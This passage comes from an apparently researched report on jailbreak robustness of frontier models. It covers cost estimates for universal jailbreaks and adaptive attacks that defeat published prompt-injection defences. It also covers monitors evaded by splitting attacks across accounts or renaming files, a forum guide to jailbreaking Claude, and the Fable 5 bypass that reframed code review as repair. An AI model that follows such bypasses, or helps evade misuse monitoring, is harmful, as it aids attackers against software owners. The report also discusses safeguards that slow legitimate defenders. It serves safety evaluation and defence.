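To calculate the correction, the researchers compare the parts of each pair of combinations, ignoring any part that all of them share. If two combinations have two parts in common and four different parts between them, their overlap $\rho_{uv}$ is 0.5. They then calculate

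$$N_{\text{ind}}=\frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\sum_v w_v^2},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\sum_u\sum_v \rho_{uv}w_uw_v}.$$

If ten jailbreaks are equally good and each pair overlaps by 0.5, $N_{\text{ind}}$ is 10 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.8. The ten then count as fewer than two distinct ideas, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 5.5.

This correction is questionable for the modeled attacker, who draws combinations at random and finds one of ten working jailbreaks just as quickly whether the ten are near copies or entirely different. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all the near copies with one fix. The corrected figure therefore partly measures how hard the problem is to fix, and is not purely a price.

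| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. By the simple average, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the more elaborate estimate, a cyber jailbreak cost $206, the most of the four domains where jailbreaks succeeded. The second method gives less weight to near copies and marginal successes, and many of the cyber jailbreaks were probably one or the other.

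Timm and colleagues tested how much their estimates changed under different assumptions. For an attacker who skipped the first screen, the median cost across domains rose from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Oddly, the estimate falls as the definition of a universal jailbreak gets stricter, partly because confirming one then takes fewer queries. The order of the models stayed the same in every variation, so it is reasonable to trust the ranking but treat the dollar amounts as rough.

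### When the search finds nothing

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers calculate a lower bound instead, using the $3/n$ limit for $n$ independent failures. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal, 1,000 random trials would miss them all with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which equals 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003.$$

Up to about 0.3% of combinations could still be universal. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 on average before finding one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a bound in dollars. The 500 expert-guided attacks can't be added to make 1,500 trials, because one person chose them and they are not a random sample.

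The toolkit can produce hundreds of millions of combinations. At a rate of 0.3%, a set of 100 million would contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The result is therefore compatible with many undiscovered jailbreaks, even among static attacks of the kind FAR.AI tested.

The bound also applies to the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, a search would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 attempts. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200.

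The bound is $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the formula includes the price of querying each model, so it can't be used to rank these models. A larger test that also found nothing would raise the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same.

Another weakness of the biology results is that the automated judge missed 20 of 60 true jailbreaks in that domain when checked against human labels. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The judge may mostly miss borderline answers, which would make this less of a problem when measuring a very effective jailbreak. Even so, for all four models, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it appears.

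### The Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues use the same set of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably make it give practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it.

The case for such a standard is that failing it shows a model lacks protection its developer could have added, though passing it proves little. Other developers already stop these attacks with publicly described defences. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A common minimum would also help against attackers who switch to a weaker model when a stronger one refuses.

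Words such as "reliably" leave some room for argument, although the 75% threshold gives them a practical meaning. A more serious problem is that developers can obtain the unredacted report and train their models on the attacks in it. A model could then pass without becoming much more robust to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help if the new versions include attacks developers haven't seen.

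### Why adaptive attacks need their own measurement

The 0.3% limit applies only to the set of combinations from which FAR.AI drew its sample. An adaptive attacker can go outside that set by writing something new after each refusal, and a thousand failed static attacks put no statistical limit on how often that will work.

Timm and colleagues also tested the older GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, but the UK institute had developed one for cyberattacks in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of expert time, not counting the years the team spent developing its methods. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's updates may have made the model harder to jailbreak by the time FAR.AI tested it, but it is still a good reason not to read "over $14,000" as the price for a skilled attacker.

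Automated search also makes expert time a less reliable measure of robustness. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that got nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' harmful requests past Anthropic's classifier. Once such a tool exists, the main costs are queries, computing and keeping accounts open. A developer can use enforcement to raise the cost of keeping accounts open, even if it can't quickly fix the classifier.

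*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the large automated study of Claude models, included adaptive attacks. It counted 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. An answer counted if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. The total for Fable 5.1 comes from only two of the four kinds of attack used on the other models, so the three totals don't rank the models fairly.

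The automated study's 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks. The study counted individual successes, and its requests ranged from weapons to insults and copyright infringement. A model can resist every universal jailbreak for weapons and still give hundreds of harmful answers on less protected subjects. The zero in FAR.AI's table therefore doesn't measure how often Fable 5 gives harmful answers under attack.

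Developers also use automated search on their own models. OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. This is a serious effort, but a total measures robustness only when reported with the number of jailbreaks found and the time each one took.

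### Newer models

FAR.AI has since tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly. Adding one short piece of text, which an attacker could reuse unchanged, raised the rate to as much as 99.4%. Once an attacker knows such a technique, each further harmful answer costs little more than an ordinary query. It is therefore worth reporting the cost of finding a jailbreak separately from the cost of using it.

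For other recent models, the available figures are mostly success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (about one in 71 attempts) and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon (about one in 18). These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because a single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, and the cost of an attempt may differ between the models.

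## From the test to the deployed service

A published attack success rate measures how often certain attackers succeeded against one version of a system, usually within a few hours or weeks. The deployed service may be easier to break than the tested version, because real attackers can invent new methods and keep trying for months. It may also be harder to break, because many tests leave out the classifiers, bans and patches that protect the service.

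### Published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often with attacks others devised before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 such defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

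Two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks. RPO adds an automatically optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and adaptive attacks beat it 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks beat it every time. The other ten target prompt injection. One of them, MetaSecAlign, also relies on training. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a public set of static attacks, but it rose to 96% in the retest.

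The researchers used the same underlying models for seven of the other defences, which makes the results easier to compare. They ran these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the data an agent reads may contain hidden instructions.

| Defence | Static attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
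|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
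| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested with those attacks on that model would have scored perfectly. On Gemini, three of the seven defences barely reduced the success of even the static attacks.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues think it unclear whether such filters would keep their modest benefit if tuned to block fewer harmless inputs. The results for GPT-5 Mini are less bleak, with Spotlighting cutting the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although the researchers expect that a larger search would overcome this too. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but most successful attacks took far fewer. The median successful search on Gemini took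 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks beat the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attackers did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

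The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker. Participants earned more points for shorter prompts, so many probably kept resubmitting attacks that already worked.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, so their retest doesn't show how hard the defences would be to break in practice. When they attacked classifiers, their program had access to the classifier's confidence score, which a customer of a hosted service normally can't see. Most of the 12 were also single research defences rather than the layered systems that leading developers run. The results are therefore better evidence about how researchers test defences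 than about any commercial service.

Adaptive attacks can still defeat leading developers' classifiers. In 2026, the automated search in the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* defeated classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. It used a very large number of queries, many of them flagged, on accounts exempt from bans.

### What tests of the model alone leave out

That exemption made the attack easier than it would have been for an ordinary customer. Many tests help the attacker even more by also removing the classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak results for the model without its full production safeguards. OpenAI does this to check one layer at a time, but a reader who took the results as a measure of ChatGPT would underestimate how well it resists jailbreaks.

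Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured how much filters help against jailbreaks. They ran published jailbreaks on 417 harmful requests and checked both the prompts and the answers with various filters. One attack worked on 99% of requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model, when the model had no other protection. Six filters missed, on average, only 4% of that attack's exchanges. Nearly every attack could be reliably detected by at least one filter.

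The models and attacks were old, and nobody had designed the attacks to get past filters. PromptGuard flagged nearly all the prompts from most of the attacks in this study, but it barely slowed the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. The tasks differed, and perhaps the versions of the filter did too, but the contrast still suggests that the filter is weaker against attacks that adapt to it. Adding a filter makes a test more realistic only if the attacker is free to adapt to it.

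### Comparing the test with the service

A test can differ from the deployed service in at least eight ways, and some of the differences push the result in opposite directions.

| What to compare | In many tests | In the service | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | One snapshot, often from before launch | Later snapshots, smaller variants, other settings | Could go either way |
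| Interface | Single prompts to the model | Long chats, customers' own system prompts, sometimes fine-tuning | Overstates robustness |
| Tools | None, or simulated ones | Web search, code, files, email | Overstates robustness |
| Languages | Mainly English | Every language the model understands | Overstates robustness if the classifiers know fewer languages |
| Request types | A few heavily guarded subjects | Anything a user might ask | Overstates robustness on other subjects |
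| Time allowed | Minutes to weeks | As long as the model stays available | Overstates robustness |
| Patches | Safeguards that stay fixed | Safeguards that change after reports | Usually understates robustness |
| Enforcement | Accounts exempt from bans | Warnings, limits and bans | Understates robustness |

A model's name alone doesn't identify which version a result covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with extra computation. It also says that most of its results come from offline tests, not the live service. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes new activation classifiers on Sol and Terra but doesn't mention them on Luna, the cheapest of the three models. A result for Sol may therefore be a fairly poor guide to Luna.

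The interface matters because results from single prompts are a poor guide to longer conversations. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of the six models it tested, and that each single-turn defence made attacks more successful in at least one setting. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this access may add weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

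A long period of testing may also miss subjects that the public tries first. SC Media reports that GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red teaming before its release in 2025, yet at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. One of them got instructions for a Molotov cocktail. That is a failure, but a much less serious one than answering the biological questions for which developers build their strongest safeguards.

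Developers can update a model's safeguards before a test of them is published, leaving the result out of date. After the UK institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a configuration problem stopped it from checking OpenAI's updated safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The published result therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI had already replaced.

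A patch may also fix only the reported attack. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, writes that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar methods. The patches may explain why FAR.AI's static attacks found no such jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, or the institute's adaptive attackers may have been better.

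During a public test, a developer may choose not to patch weaknesses it could fix, as Anthropic did in its week-long demonstration in February 2025. Once the model is deployed, the developer can even withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

OpenAI estimates how a new model will behave with ordinary users by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then automatically labeling the results. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it could measure, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

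These forecasts avoid the artificial prompts of most tests, but they provide little information about determined attackers. The conversations come from people talking to an older model, so they won't include anyone who invents a new jailbreak for Sol.

### Monitoring across requests

Because repeated attempts leave a trail of similar, suspicious prompts, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers look for patterns across many interactions.

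The same kind of monitoring can catch a project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. A separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

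Brown and colleagues built a similar attack to test monitors. A supervising model split hard hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gave those jobs to other agents that could not see the overall goal. An ordinary monitor almost always caught a split attack within one conversation, but it caught only about 20% of attacks spread over separate accounts.

Their alternative monitor scores each request for suspicion, as usual, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks them together for signs that they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step, so most users notice almost no delay.

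In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both disrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. The new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service has far more of it. If one conversation in 100,000 belonged to an attack, a 1.47% rate would mean about 1,470 disrupted conversations for each harmful one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a company can tolerate stopping only a small share of harmless traffic, so a monitor's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

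Six red-teamers then attacked the new monitor for two months with full knowledge of its design. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups, which delayed detection. Brown and colleagues partly fixed this by comparing each request with several groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts.

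Giving a monitor more text is not enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors given more of the history still missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

#### When the service cannot link the accounts

Grouping requests by content works only when an attacker's requests look different from everyone else's. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which other customers have innocent reasons to make exactly the same requests.

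Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful project. If one person controls all three, he can combine the answers on his own computer, but no harm follows if the accounts belong to three strangers. The service receives the same requests either way, so no rule based on those requests can tell the two cases apart. Sun and colleagues prove this even for an ideal monitor with a complete record of past traffic and exact information about what each answer would contribute.

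The service could still block some of these requests at random, but it would block innocent customers at the same rate. Say it can tolerate refusing 1% of them. The tasks in the study needed about four pieces each on average, so an attacker would get all four with probability

$$0.99^4\approx0.96.$$

If he could retry each blocked piece once, his chance would rise above 99.9%.

A service can stop attacks more easily if its honest customers keep their accounts for a long time, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. But Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from which requests the service blocks. They tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

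This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose only tasks in which every piece looked acceptable on its own. Many dangerous projects include at least one request that a classifier should block regardless of who sends it. The result also depends on the attacker being able to keep obtaining accounts that nobody can link together. Developers can make that harder by checking identities or charging more for new accounts, though these measures somewhat reduce privacy and access.

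### The weakest available model

An attacker who meets a strong safeguard can also switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest leading models that people can reach. As long as a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs only about $58 to find, making Claude Fable 5 even harder to break protects people only from harms that Fable 5 could help cause and Grok 4.5 couldn't.

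Criminals do switch models. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two tools advertised on hacking forums. Their makers built them on commercial models from xAI and Mistral, according to the security company Cato Networks.

Attackers can also combine a weak model with a strong one. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the difficult exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. The harmful goal was given only to the open model, which sent GPT-5.2 innocent-looking fragments of the task. Developers will miss this risk if they consider only what each model can do alone.

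### A hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a case that combines several of these problems. A Russian-speaking forum user called Trim published a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus in March 2026. Maor, who works for Cato Networks, dates the post to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March.

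The guide recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused, including Kimi, MiniMax and GLM-5. As a last resort, it suggested renting a server to run a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. It also listed where to buy grey-market access to Claude for $4. At that price, replacing a banned account costs the attacker very little, unless the developer can trace and cut off the reseller's supply.

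In June, Trim advertised a tool that scans websites for security flaws. By his account, it used Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse the serious ones and GLM-5 to write reports on how to exploit them. He said his instructions to Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Maor considers this leak very important because it would show attackers how Anthropic words its rules. That seems overstated, because the leak would not reveal how to get past Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate from its system prompt.

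Nearly everything known about the tool comes from its seller, who had reason to exaggerate. Maor calls it a commercial product, but Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help him make money. The tool also included 14 conventional scanning programs, and it isn't clear how much the jailbroken model added to them. The case is good evidence that people trade jailbreaks and know which model to try next, but it doesn't show that the tool harmed anyone.

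### What known cases cannot tell us

Other cases are better documented because the developer could check its own records. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes criminals using AI at every stage of fraud, from analysing stolen data to creating false identities. The campaign against thirty targets, which Anthropic disclosed that November, is another example.

Even good records of individual cases don't show the rate of misuse, because developers learn only about the misuse they detect and choose which cases to publish. If Anthropic published twice as many cases next year, the reason might be that criminals had become more active or that the company's monitoring had improved.

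Published cases also rarely include failed jailbreak attempts. Ten known successes could come from twenty attempts or a million, and these would imply very different safeguards. Some cases may not involve a jailbreak, because a request to organise a spreadsheet looks the same whether or not the data is stolen. To estimate how often safeguards fail in use, a developer would need to count blocked attempts and check a random sample of the traffic it allowed. Outsiders would need access to the same data to verify the estimate.

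The cases also don't show how much difference the model made. If Claude had refused, an attacker might have given up, used another model or done the work by hand.

### Safeguards as a way to buy time

No safeguard tested so far stops every attacker. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that none ever will, because a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and so can only approximate it. Attackers can always look for errors in that approximation, but CNAS thinks developers can make them very hard to find.

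The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on today's most capable models are worthwhile because they can delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. They can't prevent it, since the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. More and more developers will be able to build one, and some will protect it badly. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of an ability and malicious users getting practical access to it.

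Cybersecurity is the clearest example. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its safeguards may give companies time to fix those flaws before criminals find them. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-5.6, which it considers better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The company reserves the model's most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders and warns that defenders' advantage may shrink as models improve.

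The buffer ends when someone finds a practical jailbreak or releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. In December 2025, the institute cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, even perfect safeguards on closed models would provide a buffer of less than a year. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. If another leading model is just as capable and much easier to jailbreak, there may be no buffer.

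How long safeguards delay an attack also depends on the attacker. The institute's automated attack took months to develop. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it. Safeguards like these should delay a novice for much longer than a government's hacking team, but the novice's delay can end as soon as an expert publishes a working jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken model may be nearly as useful as an unguarded one.

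Safeguards that delay attackers also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and admits that this creates friction for harmless users, who can retry blocked requests on less capable models. A weaker model may not be good enough for a security engineer trying to fix a flaw before criminals find it, so strict safeguards can slow down the people who are supposed to use the time gained by delaying attackers. Giving vetted defenders fuller access reduces this problem, but small organisations without a security team may struggle to qualify, and they also tend to be slow to install others' fixes.

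## Responding to a reported jailbreak: the Fable 5 case

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to judge how dangerous it is before deciding how fast to act and whether to keep the model running. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government judged the same report very differently, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

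On Thursday evening, Amazon sent administration officials a report that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat.

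The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before applied export controls to AI models or to access to them. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

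On 26 June, the department let a first group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers had collected open-source code with known flaws and written new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts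 that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same output described differently, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same work on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest, could produce the demonstration.

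This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers almost nothing new, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Known and planted flaws are easy to find, and a weaker model's success in finding them doesn't show whether the same bypass would have let Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could.

### The government's concern and its critics

The administration worried more about what the bypass might give people access to. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said it got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate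 a cyberweapon is bound to be serious.

Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the workaround had given access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Neither Anthropic's tests nor Moussouris's description supports this claim. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

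The government may have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged no other departments had reviewed it, but said the law did not require that for this kind of letter. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had in June and the new ones, and agree that both are extremely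 strong. If so, the original safeguards do not seem to have justified a recall.

The Decoder reports that more than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Senator Mark Warner says in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that export limits on AI models may sometimes be right, but that they need clear rules and consistent standards.

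Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, criticised both the government and Anthropic in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thought the government had no technical case, but that Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway while it argued, because refusing the White House was bound to go badly. He also gave the best reply to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which is that a jailbreak has still got past the safeguards even if it does little harm.

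Mowshowitz doubts that the bypass unlocked Fable 5's dangerous capabilities, and he proposes an experiment to test this. Testers would take real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit the code using Fable 5 and the bypass, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass would have added nothing on that task. Testers would need consent from the code's maintainers, and they would have to run several such tasks before a null result meant much. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test like this.

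### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that the bypass had worked only on requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic calls this range of requests the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones all score above 70. A jailbreak disguises requests so that each scores 20 points lower. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, a dangerous request that would have scored 85 now scores 65 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 45, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored 65 or less, none of which are dangerous. But the classifier then also blocks every ordinary request that scores between 45 and 70.

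A margin like this protects only against fairly weak disguises. A disguise that lowered scores by 40 would get dangerous requests past even the stricter threshold, and a universal jailbreak has a similar effect across a whole domain.

In July, Anthropic published its categories for Fable 5's cyber classifiers:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
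| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing | Block, until Anthropic can identify legitimate users better |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

By this scheme, finding the flaws described in the Amazon report was low-risk because other models could find them too. Finding a flaw that no other widely available model can find counts as high-risk, but the request may be worded identically. A classifier can't easily tell from a request to check code how well hidden the flaws are, or whether there are any. So a bypass that looks minor on easy code could be more serious on hard code, which is another reason to run Mowshowitz's experiment.

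The margin also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not test the model fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all Fable 5 users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic says it needs those records to investigate jailbreaks.

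### The new classifier and its cost

Although Anthropic considered the bypass harmless, it worked with the government to train a classifier against it. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the model may occasionally still reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

That figure covers one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles rewordings or combinations with other methods. Even the original technique may get through if an attacker repeats it often enough.

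Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the patch probably did very little to hinder an attacker with the code in the Amazon report. The patch may matter more for code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says the new classifier proved her right. She argues that most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos and now get a weaker model for daily defensive work, while attackers can use foreign or downloadable models. She also expects other US developers to make their safeguards oversensitive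 to avoid similar treatment. Without Anthropic's figures on blocked requests, outsiders can't tell how much this hurts defenders. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris to read the report, so her criticism makes her earlier defence of Fable 5 more credible.

### Four criteria for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the total of four scores:

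- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how these work. The first gets a model to find one unusual type of flaw in one company's routers. The second is a reusable block of text that gets expert-level help with most kinds of cyberattack.

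| Criterion | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
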